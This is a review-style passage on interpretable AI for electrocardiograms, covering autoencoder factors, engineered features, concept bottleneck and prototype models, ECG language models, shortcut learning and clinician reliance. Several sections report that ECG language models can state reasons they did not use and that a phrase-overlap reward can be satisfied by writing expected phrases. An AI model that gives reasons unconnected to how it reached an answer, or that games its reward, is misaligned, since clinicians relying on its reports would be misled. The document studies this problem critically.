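The hospital's rule-based ECG software averaged only 0.73 on the diagnostic statements. FactorECG was clearly worse than the network at detecting an enlarged left ventricle and low QRS voltage, most likely because its decoder does not always reconstruct the R wave at the right height.

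The factors also showed that a raised ST segment was important to the LVEF model's predictions, which suggests that the model was partly detecting patients who were having a heart attack. Such patients are common in a large hospital but rare in a screening programme, so the model might do worse in screening.

However, the LVEF and mortality models were boosted decision trees rather than logistic regressions. These trees combine the factors in complicated ways, and the researchers used SHAP to work out how much each factor contributed. A clinician can inspect these models' inputs, but still depends on an after-the-fact explanation of how the inputs produce the prediction.

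### Drawing a factor and naming it

A factor that can be drawn doesn't necessarily correspond to a clinical concept. Factor 10 comes close, with a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate. But the strongest correlations between any factor and the PR interval, QT interval and QRS duration are only 0.62, 0.52 and 0.47 in absolute value. The best factor for QRS duration therefore explains just 22% of its variance.

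Most familiar properties are spread over several factors. Three factors describe the size of the P wave, and three others describe delayed conduction through the ventricles. One of the conduction factors, factor 30, is also related to repolarisation. Someone looking at a drawing of this factor can describe how the trace changes, but no single clinical term covers the change.

The drawings also start from the average ECG. Because the decoder is non-linear, the same factor may change the trace differently in a patient with a bundle branch block. Starting the drawing from that patient's own factor values would show whether it does.

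The earlier paper *Interpretable Feature Generation in ECG Using a Variational Autoencoder* (Kuznetsov, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2021) used a model to reduce a heartbeat to 25 features and described them as interpretable "in many cases". That description seems fair for FactorECG too.

Some uses don't require knowing what a factor represents. *Dynamic prediction of malignant ventricular arrhythmias using neural networks* trained its own autoencoder on averaged six-lead beats and used the resulting factors to predict dangerous rhythms in patients with implanted defibrillators. *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants* looked for genetic influences on similar factors. If a factor were associated with a gene for a particular ion channel, that could suggest what the factor represents.

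### What each restriction costs

Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, dispute what FactorECG's results suggest, that using inspectable features barely reduces accuracy. They trained an autoencoder with 80 informative factors on ECGs from Boston and Brazil, then compared six models on the same Boston test set. Each row of the table adds a restriction or changes the type of model.

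| Model and input | Average error in age (years) | Sex (AUROC) | Death within five years (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ten seconds of ECG | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Convolutional network, averaged beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Convolutional network, autoencoder's copy of that beat | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small neural network, 80 factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model, 80 factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
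| SCAN, 80 factors | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The linear model's error in estimating age is 2.54 years larger than the first network's. Averaging the beats accounts for 0.10 years of this, and details lost in the autoencoder's copy account for another 0.73. The largest part, 1.66 years, comes from replacing the small neural network with a linear model. The factors contain much more information about age than a linear model can extract, so even with 80 factors, that information is not simply a sum of separate contributions from each one.

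SCAN (symbol-concept association network) also works in the opposite direction. Given only an age, it estimates the typical factors for people of that age, and the decoder turns them into an ECG. As age increased, the generated ECGs showed a longer PR interval, a lower QRS complex and an axis shifted to the left, all of which cardiologists already associate with ageing. But SCAN was the least accurate model on all three tasks.

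Several differences could explain why FactorECG lost so little accuracy. The network it was compared with received only the averaged beat, so the comparison did not measure what is lost by averaging. This probably matters most for mortality, where Patlatzoglou and colleagues found that averaging alone lowered the AUROC by 0.03. FactorECG also used boosted trees rather than a linear model for its two harder tasks. Finally, the comparison network for mortality was less accurate than the one Raghunath and colleagues had built. The Utrecht researchers attribute this to differences between the patients, but FactorECG might also have lost more accuracy relative to a better-trained network.

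Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth keeping. The network trained on real averaged beats did about 9% worse when given the autoencoder's copies, so it had relied on details the autoencoder discards. These may include real signs of disease, but also pacemaker spikes or faint muscle noise, which could be associated with the outcome for reasons specific to the hospital.

### Starting from measurements

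A model built on engineered features doesn't need its features named afterward, because people define them before training. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Amyloidosis* describes an early example by Tison and colleagues, who produced interpretable profiles of 36,186 ECGs. They combined convolutional networks with hidden Markov models, a statistical method for dividing a signal into stages. Their model for cardiac amyloidosis, in which protein deposits stiffen the heart, had an AUROC of 0.86. The AUROCs of the deep networks in the same review range from 0.84 to 0.91. These figures are similar, but they can't be used to rank the models because each team used different patients.

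*Artificial Intelligence in Clinics* describes a random forest that used 73 features of wave shape to detect ischaemic heart disease in patients without ST elevation. The model reached an AUROC of 0.87 on external data. Such a model is useful for these patients because they lack the most obvious sign.

*Automated detection of arrhythmias using a novel interpretable feature set* (2025) cut 654 features to 159 without losing accuracy in sorting ECGs into nine diagnostic classes. It reports F1 scores comparable to those of deep networks. An F1 score is high only if the model finds most true cases and raises few false alarms.

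| Diagnosis | F1 in cross-validation | F1 on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| All nine classes | 81% | 68% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 89% | 79% |
| Conduction blocks | 87% | 75% |

The drop on outside data shows that a model built on defined features can still fail to transfer to other hospitals. Some of the features are also hard to inspect because they come from methods such as the wavelet transform, which splits a signal into short ripples of different widths. A wavelet coefficient has an exact definition, but few cardiologists could say whether a particular value is normal. The model combines its 159 features using boosted trees, so it too needs SHAP to explain its predictions.

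In the comparisons by Zvuloni and colleagues, engineered features performed as well as deep networks for standard abnormalities of rhythm and conduction, but considerably worse for age. Doctors can't reliably see a weak heart muscle on an ECG, yet both FactorECG and the standard measurements that Hughes and colleagues used came close to a deep network at detecting it. The loss in performance therefore depends on whether the features contain the relevant information, which they can do even when no reader has learned to combine them.

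### Concepts as a compulsory step

A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts, such as a wide QRS complex or a missing P wave, and then predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A cardiologist who measures the QRS complex and finds it narrow can correct that estimate and see how the diagnosis changes.

Such models need training ECGs labelled for every concept. According to *TRACE* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026), they can also be less accurate than ordinary networks, and the concepts they learn may differ from the intended ones. Suppose a network scored wide QRS complexes 0.90 in men and 0.93 in women. A flexible second stage could use the difference to infer the patient's sex, although the only visible concept would be QRS width.

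TRACE requires labels only for diagnoses. It compresses each ECG to 32 numbers, divided in advance into groups of 16 for blood supply, 8 for the heart's structure and 8 for electrical conduction. The output for conduction disorders can use only the conduction group, and the output for an enlarged ventricle can use only the structure group. Training penalizes correlation between the groups.

On PTB-XL and another public dataset, TRACE outperformed ordinary classifiers on five broad diagnostic classes. Removing the division and the penalty lowered its average F1 by 11.3 points on PTB-XL. The design therefore did not reduce accuracy for these classes.

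Dividing the numbers evidently helped, but the medical logic of the division did not make the model more accurate. When Jia and colleagues trained versions with the diagnoses assigned arbitrarily to the parts, the AUROCs were within 0.0034 of the original model's, and the F1 scores were statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

The model also calculates all three parts from the same 128 numbers, which summarise the whole ECG, so the conduction part could contain information about age or a thickened ventricle. Anyone can check which numbers the model used for a diagnosis, but calling them "conduction" doesn't establish what they represent.

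### Classification by example

Prototype models compare a new ECG with stored examples. If a segment closely resembles a stored example of left bundle branch block, the score for that diagnosis rises, and the clinician can see the two traces side by side. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) notes that this suits clinicians, who often recall typical cases when making a judgement.

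*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) trained a prototype model on about 87,000 heartbeats in five groups, and two cardiologists confirmed that the prototypes were meaningful. *ProtoSSL* (2026) uses one-second segments of 12-lead ECGs. It learns prototypes from a large collection without diagnostic labels, then assigns the prototypes to diagnoses and matches them to examples in PTB-XL.

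*ProtoSSL* also asked people with formal training in ECG interpretation to judge the explanations for four diagnoses that produce distinctive ECG shapes: infarction at the front of the heart, left and right bundle branch block, and premature ventricular beats. The study included only ECGs with one dominant abnormality that both compared models had classified correctly. This isolates the quality of the explanations, but it cannot show whether a stored example would help a clinician notice a wrong prediction.

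A prototype model measures similarity between embeddings, while the clinician compares the traces by eye. Two segments may have similar embeddings because both have a notched QRS complex, or because they came from the same type of recorder. As with a heat map, the clinician has to guess which property mattered. Changing one property of the new ECG and recalculating the similarity would help identify which one it was.

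### Language models that give reasons

Language models can describe in words the ECG features that support a diagnosis. *GEM* (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that accepts both the voltages and an image of the ECG. Separate encoders turn the two inputs into embeddings, and further layers convert these into a form that the language model can process alongside a question. The model then writes a report, which might cite a QRS duration above 120 ms and a particular wave pattern in V1 as evidence for a right bundle branch block.

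Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the explanations in GEM's training data. A program first measured 14 quantities, such as the PR interval, for every beat in each of the 12 leads. GPT-4o then used these measurements, with instructions on how to interpret them, to write about 30,000 explanations. GEM learned to produce similar text from the ECG without being given the measurements. When it reports a QRS duration, it might have estimated the number from the trace or written one that usually accompanies the diagnosis.

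GPT-4o also graded the results. It gave GEM about 86% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 76% for PULSE, an earlier ECG language model. For citing specific ECG features, GEM scored about 75 out of 100 and PULSE scored 50. Reports score higher on these measures when they resemble a good explanation. Cardiologists sometimes disagreed even with the reference answers. In one case, GPT-4o found no evidence of ischaemia, but a cardiologist suspected it in the chest leads.

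Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-R1*, tried to make the reasons more reliable. They took a step-by-step procedure from an ECG textbook and had a language model apply it to measured features, again producing 30,000 training examples. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a high reward. Part of the reward was

evidence score for one step = reference phrases that appear in the response / all reference phrases

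If the reference for the conduction step contained three phrases and the response contained two of them, that step scored 0.67. A correct diagnosis and the presence of written reasoning also added to the total score.

Four cardiologists rated ECG-R1's analyses of 100 test cases at 4.34 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.89 for GEM. ECG-R1's reports seem to contain fewer medical errors, but the evidence score compares text with text, so the model can score well by writing phrases that usually go with the diagnosis. *Reasoning Before Diagnosis* (2026) describes a model whose reward covers only the final diagnosis and the format of the reasoning.

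Other systems use evidence from outside the ECG. *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026) combines a classifier's prediction and a Grad-CAM heat map with passages from ECG textbooks. Grad-CAM has a poor record on ECGs, so a fluent report could make an unfaithful map more convincing. *CARE-ECG* checks its text against clinical evidence that it retrieves. *ECG-LLM* avoids retrieval because it can shift the interpretation from the model to an outside source. A patient's QRS width still has to be checked on the ECG, since a textbook can only confirm that left bundle branch block widens the complex in general.

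### Checking the reasons against the waveform

*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compares stated evidence with the recording. Its software locates and measures each wave, converts the measurements into findings and applies diagnostic rules that three specialists approved. The benchmark contains more than 6,400 cases covering 17 diagnoses.

A model first predicts whether the ECG shows a given diagnosis. Then, for each finding needed to support that diagnosis, it must select the right criterion, determine whether the finding is present, identify where it appears or how large it is, and determine whether the evidence is sufficient. For a wide QRS complex, for example, it must select the segment that contains the complex and the range that contains its duration.

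Two physicians answered the same questions on 73 cases from PTB-XL.

| | First diagnosis correct | Every step correct | Right segment | Right measurement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 79% | 3% | 28% | 26% |
| ECG-R1 | 85% | 8% | 26% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 7% | 53% | 36% |
| General practitioner | 86% | 56% | 100% | 95% |
| Internal medicine specialist | 86% | 71% | 99% | 100% |

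ECG-R1 matched the physicians on the first diagnosis, but it scored close to chance when asked where a wave was (chance is about 25%) or how long it lasted (about 20%). So its correct diagnoses can't usually have depended on the measurements it would give as evidence.

The figures for completing every step make the models look worse than they are. A case takes about eight answers, so even someone who got each answer right 90% of the time would complete only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of cases. Oh and colleagues gave GEM and ECG-R1 only images, although both can also use the voltages. ECG-R1 did poorly with the unfamiliar format and often answered that it needed more findings when it already had them all. Newer general models have since replaced Gemini 3 Flash. The answer format doesn't fully explain the low scores, though, because the results were similar when the models could state locations and measurements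 freely.

Without the ECG, ECG-R1's accuracy on the first diagnosis fell from 86% to 50% on the full set of PTB-XL cases. Chance is 50%, so the model does use the trace to make a diagnosis. But its average progress through the four steps for each finding fell only from 1.79 to 1.51, so most of that progress evidently came from medical knowledge that the model can produce without the patient's ECG.

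A model can give a correct reason for a diagnosis without having used that reason to reach it. Suppose a model recognises left bundle branch block from the overall shape of the trace and then writes that the QRS complex lasts 150 ms. The measurement may be correct, and a cardiologist would accept it as evidence, but the model could have reached the same diagnosis without it. Having the model write the reason first doesn't rule this out, because the embedding may already contain enough information to determine the diagnosis.

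Written findings can influence some models' diagnoses. When Oh and colleagues gave Hulu-Med, a general medical model, all the correct findings, its accuracy rose from 57% to 99%. For a model like ECG-R1, which already diagnoses well from the trace, a stricter test would be to supply a false finding, such as a QRS duration of 90 ms, with an ECG that shows a clear left bundle branch block. If the diagnosis stayed the same whatever the written duration, the model would not be relying on that part of its stated reasoning.

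## How can a new physiological sign be told from an artefact?

An explanation can locate the pattern behind a prediction, and a generator can draw it, but neither shows that the pattern comes from the heart, and it may be a shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes shortcut learning as reliance on correlations that hold in the training data but have no causal connection with the task. A shortcut reduces training error just as well as a real sign does, so accuracy on similar data can't distinguish the two.

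### Where shortcuts come from

Each make of ECG recorder samples and filters the signal in its own way, which leaves traces that a network can detect. When hospitals record different kinds of patients on different machines, a network can use these traces to help predict the diagnosis. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,888 ECGs from the two most common recorders at one site in PTB-XL. On one recorder, 82% of the ECGs were normal, compared with 29% on the other. If the two had contributed equal numbers, knowing only which recorder made each ECG would be enough to separate normal from abnormal ones with an AUROC of about 0.77. Even among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe on ECGFounder's embeddings told the two recorders apart with an AUROC of 0.96.

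In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) planted shortcuts in ECG training data to measure how much they harm a network's performance. They added an artefact to 98% of the PTB-XL training ECGs that showed an infarction and to 2% of the others. One network was trained with mains hum, another with a calibration pulse at the start of the recording, and a third with a "muscle filter" that removes detail above about 20 Hz. On new ECGs, half of which were randomly given the artefact, the AUROC for infarction was only 0.67 to 0.69. The artefact alone could reverse 81% of the infarction calls for the hum, 91% for the pulse and 75% for the filter. The association was extreme, and the team kept only networks that it clearly harmed, so these figures don't show how much harm a shortcut usually does.

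Treatment can also reveal the diagnosis. A pacemaker leaves narrow spikes on the trace, beta-blockers slow the heart, and digoxin bends the ST segment. *ECG for high-throughput screening of multiple diseases* (2022) warns that the features its networks use may reflect medication, lifestyle or other illnesses that often accompany the disease. Unlike mains hum, a pacemaker spike carries information about the patient's heart. But it mostly identifies patients whose doctors already know about the problem, so it is of little use in screening.

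Age and sex can also be proxies for illness. *Prognostic Significance and Associations of Neural Network–Derived Electrocardiographic Features* (Sau, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which age and sex alone predicted death within five years with an AUROC of 0.78. A network trained to predict mortality could therefore rank patients fairly well just by inferring their age and sex.

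Subtracting the patient's true age from the ECG age doesn't fully solve this problem. *Artificial intelligence-predicted ECG age gap as a biomarker* (2025) points out that the gap depends on age. Networks pull uncertain estimates towards the average. If the average age is 60 and estimates typically lie 70% as far from it as true ages do, a typical 80-year-old gets an estimate of 74 and a typical 40-year-old gets 46. Patients with large positive gaps therefore tend to be young, so comparing their death rate with other people's mixes the effect of the gap with the effect of age.

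### Recording settings and ECG age

*Enhancing ECG-based heart age* (Ansari, Qaraqe and colleagues, 2024) varied the sampling rate and length of the PTB-XL recordings and retrained two age-prediction networks at each setting, one based on the Mayo design and the other on the Brazilian design of Lima and colleagues. The table gives the square root of their mean squared errors, a typical error in years.

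| Change | Network design | Typical error before | Typical error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 samples a second | Mayo | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 to 300 samples a second | Brazilian | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Ten seconds to two seconds | Mayo | 10.1 | 11.0 |

The largest improvement probably arose because the Brazilian design works better, or trains better, on longer inputs, and has little to do with the ECG. Ansari and colleagues produced the 300-sample recordings by interpolating the 100-sample ones, so the extra points contain no new detail.

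Because they retrained the networks each time, these results measure how accurate a network can be at each setting, not how far an estimate shifts when a hospital changes its equipment. Ansari and colleagues came closer to measuring this shift when they applied the network trained in Brazil, unchanged, to the German ECGs. Its typical error was 12.4 years, compared with 10.2 for the same design trained on German data. They attribute the gap to differences between the populations, but the recorders and the patients' illnesses probably differed as well. Retraining part of the network on 125 German ECGs reduced the error to 10.9 years, which fits either explanation.

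To isolate the effect of recording conditions, researchers need to record the same person repeatedly without changing the network. *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions* did this with a commercial machine that sorts people into four classes of atrial fibrillation risk. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.72 for recordings within four minutes and 0.47 over 15 minutes. Over the longer period, 13% of participants moved by more than one class. Moving the chest electrodes up or down made such jumps more common, but noise did not. Swapping the arm electrodes, a common mistake, can have a much larger effect. When Varam and colleagues simulated this, their network classified 99% of normal ECGs as abnormal.

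The choice of network also matters. *Electrocardiogram derived heart age models agreement, accuracy and predictive ability* applied three age networks to the same Norwegian cohort. The difference between any two networks' estimates typically fell within about nine years of its average. Lima and colleagues had treated a gap of more than eight years between estimated and actual age as a warning sign, so a patient could easily fall into the high-risk group with one network and not with another.

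### What each check can rule out

The table lists five checks on an unnamed feature, roughly in order of how strongly they support a physiological origin.

| Check | What a positive result makes unlikely | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at other sites and on other recorders | A quirk of one hospital or machine | A shortcut that all the sites share |
| Adjusting for known measurements, age and sex | A mere copy of those quantities | Anything unmeasured or badly measured |
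| Removing the feature and rerunning the model | A feature that the model ignores | Any shortcut that the model uses |
| Linking the feature to imaging or tissue | A pattern unrelated to the body | Age, body size or another illness |
| Linking the feature to genes | A pure recording artefact | Inherited body build, or treatment of an inherited disease |

### Other hospitals and other recorders

According to *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022), testing a model on data from elsewhere can reveal a shortcut if the shortcut is absent from that data. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* describes models for heart failure, Parkinson's disease and other conditions that passed this kind of test. Researchers built them on ECGs from one company's information system and tested them on ECGs from another's. Each company filters the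 signal differently, so these models probably don't depend heavily on one company's filter.

A shortcut that exists at every test site will pass, however many sites there are. Suppose that 60% of patients with a weak heart muscle take a certain drug, compared with 5% of other patients, and that a network detects only the drug's effect on the ECG. Its AUROC is

(0.60 + 0.95) / 2 ≈ 0.78

A drug's effect on the ECG will be the same at every hospital that prescribes the drug in the same way. A network that had only learned to recognise treated patients would therefore pass external validation. Testing it on ECGs recorded before treatment began would expose the problem. The tests of the sudden-death network in San Diego and Taiwan make a Swedish recording quirk unlikely, but for the same reason they can't exclude a treatment effect common to all three places.

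A drop in accuracy at a new site also does not prove that the model relied on a shortcut. Varam and colleagues included a control case in which the second "hospital" had no artefact but sicker patients. The network did worse there too, because the patients were harder to classify.

Mussabayeva and colleagues found that performance at new sites is also a poor indicator of how much information a model's embeddings contain about where an ECG was recorded. In PTB-XL, the two models whose embeddings contained the most site information, ECGFounder and MERL, were among those that performed well at other sites. A model with almost no site information performed worst. In a comparison on brain recordings, the relation was reversed.

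### Adjusting for what is already known

The phenogroup study by Sau and colleagues shows how much an association can shrink after adjustment. They removed the final layer of the Brazilian network that recognises six abnormalities of rhythm and conduction, leaving 5,120 learned features. They then applied k-means to these features to sort the first ECGs of 1,558,421 Brazilian patients into three groups, called phenogroups, without using any information about who died.

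Over an average of 3.7 years, 6.1% of the patients in group B died, compared with 2.2% in group A. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 2.57. Adjusting for age, sex, known heart conditions and the six ECG diagnoses reduced it to 1.20, which removed about four-fifths of the association on a logarithmic scale.

The result for normal ECGs is weaker still. *Neural network-derived electrocardiographic features have prognostic significance* (Sau, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, reports that group B still had a higher death rate among 92,138 patients whose ECGs physicians had read as normal (hazard ratio 1.65). The published version adds that this difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The grouping may therefore add little to what doctors already know about risk in people with normal ECGs.

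Sau and colleagues applied the same groups, without retraining, to five other cohorts from Brazil, Britain and the United States. Group B had a higher rate of death or major cardiovascular events in all five before adjustment, and in three after it. The exceptions were Brazilian public servants and patients with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. In the British civil servants of the Whitehall II study, the hazard ratio was 1.61 after adjustment for age and several standard ECG measurements, so the groups seem to help predict risk beyond those measurements. But group B also had a higher risk of dying from causes unrelated to the heart (1.54), which suggests that the features partly reflect general health or ageing.

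Adjustment can mislead in two ways. The Brazilian patients reported their own medical histories, so some illnesses were probably missing from the data, and a feature that detected them would look new. Adjusting for a consequence of the disease can also hide a real sign. If scarring both slurs the QRS complex and widens it, adjusting for QRS duration removes part of the effect of scarring.

### Removing the feature

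Mussabayeva and colleagues tested whether a classifier depends on the recorder, rather than whether a probe can read the recorder from the embedding. They fitted one classifier to the embeddings as they were, with most normal ECGs coming from one machine. They fitted a control classifier after weighting the ECGs so that the recorder and the diagnosis were unrelated. Then they weighted the same test ECGs in two ways, once to preserve the original association and once to reverse it, and calculated

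excess vulnerability = drop in the first classifier's AUROC − drop in the control's AUROC

Here, the drop is how much AUROC falls when the association is reversed. Both classifiers receive the same ECGs, so the difference between their drops comes from the association the first one was trained on.

Next, they removed the direction in the embedding that best separated the two recorders among patients with the same diagnosis. For comparison, they also removed 100 random directions, one at a time. CLEF-Small is a single-lead foundation model.

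| | ECGFounder | CLEF-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Excess vulnerability | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| Excess vulnerability after removal | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Change in ordinary AUROC | −0.004 | −0.039 |

In both models, removing the recorder direction reduced the vulnerability more than removing any of the random directions. ECGFounder lost almost no accuracy, so its classifier evidently didn't need that direction for the diagnosis. CLEF-Small's accuracy fell by nearly four times the 0.01 that the team had decided in advance to tolerate. Its recorder direction also contained information about the diagnosis, and the test can't show whether that information came from the heart.

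Much of the apparent dependence on the recorder may be dependence on which patients the hospital recorded with it, and when. A classifier given only age, sex and the year of recording had an excess vulnerability of 0.061, about the same as CLEF-Small's.

This method works only if someone already suspects the recorder and has a label for it. Varam and colleagues tested whether a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, could find a shortcut without a label. They gave it the network's weights and some practice ECGs, and let it run the network up to 30 times. They told it that the network did worse at a second hospital, especially on infarctions, and that the network should not rely on anything in the recording that doesn't come from the heart. This strongly hinted at an artefact but didn't reveal which one. Claude correctly identified all three artefacts and did not invent one in the control case.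 After it edited the weights, the artefacts could reverse at most 2% of infarction calls, and the AUROC rose to between 0.84 and 0.86. Conventional retraining did slightly better, but the best retraining methods required knowing the cause. The researchers ran each case only once, and real shortcuts are likely to be subtler than these.

Removing a feature can't by itself distinguish a sign from an artefact. If flattening a slurred downstroke lowers the predicted risk, the network uses the slur, just as Varam's networks used the hum. We know that hum doesn't come from the heart, but we don't yet know whether an unnamed feature does.

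### Imaging and tissue

A scan provides evidence from outside the ECG. In UK Biobank, Sau and colleagues found that people in group B had larger heart chambers and a lower LVEF than people in group A. According to the preprint, they first removed the effects of age and sex. However, group B was also associated with higher bone mineral content, which suggests that body size explains part of the difference.

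*Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* (Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues, 2025) adapted the FactorECG autoencoder to 41,927 people in UK Biobank. Its 32 factors, together with age and sex, explained 49% of the variance in left ventricular mass but only 14% of the variance in LVEF. They explained more variance than standard ECG measurements did for every heart property tested. The factors therefore contain real anatomical information that the usual intervals and axes miss, although some of the 49% comes from age and sex.

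Imaging is convincing evidence for a new sign only if the ECG recording conditions don't vary with the illness. If a hospital records its sickest patients on one ECG machine, that machine's electrical hum will be associated with scarring on their scans. Research cohorts such as UK Biobank reduce this risk because volunteers attend a planned visit rather than having an ECG because they are ill. A hospital study would need to compare patients with and without the feature who were recorded on the same machine. Scientific American reports signs of fibrosis in the scans of high-risk patients in the sudden-death study, but these scans don't yet provide that comparison for the slur in aVL.

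Tissue samples could identify scarring more directly. But doctors rarely have reason to take them from people who seem healthy, so a study that relied on them would mostly include patients who were already ill.

### Genes

A strong association between a learned feature and a genetic variant is good evidence that at least part of the feature comes from the body, because people inherit their genes before their ECG is recorded and don't inherit recording artefacts such as mains hum. The lack of an association proves little, because a real physiological sign can have a cause that isn't genetic, such as the parasite that causes heart damage in Chagas disease.

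Sau and colleagues compared 12.7 million variants between groups A and B in 31,119 UK Biobank participants. Four regions of the genome, or loci, reached significance.

| Gene at the locus | Known role |
|---|---|
| *SCN5A* | Encodes a sodium channel that starts the electrical impulse in heart cells |
| *SCN10A* | Encodes another sodium channel, linked to conduction and atrial fibrillation |
| *CAV1* | Encodes a membrane protein linked to atrial fibrillation and ventricular arrhythmias |
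| *ARHGAP24* | Helps to regulate blood vessel growth and cell shape, with no established role in the heart |

Three of the four genes have known roles in conduction or arrhythmia, so a recording artefact is unlikely to explain the groups as a whole. However, the network had learned to recognise conduction disorders, and people in group B had longer PR intervals, QRS complexes and QT intervals. Earlier studies had already linked all three to *CAV1* and *ARHGAP24*, so the genetic result may reflect measurements that every ECG machine prints rather than a new sign.

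The loci were similar when Sau and colleagues excluded people with any of the six diagnoses, but differences in ECG intervals among the remaining people could still explain them. A PR interval of 195 ms, for example, is much longer than one of 140 ms but doesn't count as heart block. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, height and body mass index, but the paper doesn't list ECG intervals among the adjustments. Adding them would show whether the learned features have genetic associations independent of the intervals.

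Yeung and colleagues found more loci by analysing each of their 32 factors separately. They identified 170, including 29 not previously linked to the ECG. In the main analysis, 73 of 164 loci came from 11 factors that hardly varied between people. FactorECG's developers had found no useful information in such factors, so genetic analysis may reveal biological signals in features that otherwise look negligible. However, these 11 factors overlap with the others, and some of their loci may be duplicates.

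Many of the loci are not specific to the heart. Earlier studies had linked 34 of them to height, 32 to blood pressure and 10 to heel bone density. A variant that makes the chest larger could change the ECG by increasing the distance between the heart and the electrodes. That feature would be inherited and biological, but it would not be a sign of heart muscle disease. A treatment shortcut could also produce a genetic association. If a variant raises blood pressure and doctors treat the high blood pressure with beta-blockers, the variant will be associated with the drug's effect on the ECG.

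A genetic association also doesn't show that the ECG sign causes disease. A variant in *SCN5A* could widen the QRS complex by slowing conduction, and separately make dangerous rhythms more likely. The wide complex would then predict those rhythms without causing them. The genetic findings for ECG age have the same limit.

Mendelian randomisation uses genetic data to investigate cause and effect. If a trait causes a disease, variants that increase the trait should increase the risk of the disease. The method assumes that the variants affect the disease only through that trait, which is hard to defend for a gene such as *SCN5A*. In their preprint, Sau and colleagues refer to such an analysis and report effects in both directions between the phenogroups and heart disease, but the published version leaves it out.

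A sign can help predict a disease without causing it. Causation matters when someone proposes to treat the sign itself, for example by giving a drug because it narrows the QRS complex. Justifying the drug would take a trial showing that patients given it have fewer dangerous rhythms or live longer.

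## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

A network may warn that a patient has a weak heart muscle when the doctor sees nothing unusual on the ECG. The doctor can then order an ultrasound scan or ignore the warning. An explanation helps if it makes doctors more likely to act on correct warnings and to ignore false ones. Few studies measure this. Most ask clinicians whether they like an explanation or whether it makes them trust the model more, which doesn't show whether their decisions improve.

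### Trusting a model and judging it well

In a hypothetical set of 100 ECGs on which doctors and a network disagree, the network is right about 60 and the doctors are right about the other 40. The table shows how many final diagnoses are correct, depending on how often the doctors switch to the network's answer.

| | Doctors accept the network's right answers | Doctors accept its wrong answers | Correct diagnoses |
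|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Explanation that is equally persuasive for right and wrong answers | 80% | 80% | 48 + 8 = 56 |
| Explanation that exposes wrong answers | 80% | 20% | 48 + 32 = 80 |

The persuasive explanation improves accuracy a little, but only because the network is right more often than the doctors. If the network were right about only 40 of the 100, the same explanation would reduce the correct diagnoses from 50 to 44. So higher accuracy in an experiment doesn't prove that an explanation helped anyone judge the model.

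In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. They call reliance appropriate when clinicians rely on a model if its estimate is better than their own and don't if it is worse. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of the wider medical literature, found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together.

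### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians disagree about how much explanation they need. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 British clinicians who use ECGs. Most had no strong wish to know how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor wanted to know less, because there was already too much to deal with. By contrast, 79% of clinicians in an acute-care survey said understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust (*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*).

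These answers can be reconciled because the British interviewees were imagining a system with guaranteed accuracy, whereas only 47% of the clinicians in the survey thought that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights.

Many clinicians like visual explanations. *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (2022) describes interviews about a system that detects poor recordings. Every group interviewed preferred heat maps to the other types of explanation. Some interviewees worried that doctors would leave the work to the AI if they thought it performed better than they did. A trainee anaesthetist told Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues that highlighting part of an ECG shows that the system has detected it, which "automatically adds weight" to the system's conclusion. Highlighting would add the same weight if the conclusion were wrong.

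*Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians in usability studies found heat maps and similar displays "somewhat helpful". The displays mostly reassured them and rarely changed how they treated patients. The review cites a survey of 45 studies, which concluded that explainable AI for ECGs is fragmented and not yet validated well enough for clinical use. The review doesn't report how many clinicians took part in the usability studies or what tasks they performed, so its summary is evidence only about clinicians' attitudes.

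Clinicians can also give high ratings to less accurate explanations. In a study by Jin and colleagues, four cardiologists rated written ECG reports. They rated the language model PULSE slightly higher than GEM for avoiding medical errors, but lower for completeness and quality of reasoning. Jin and colleagues think PULSE made fewer errors because its reports are shorter.

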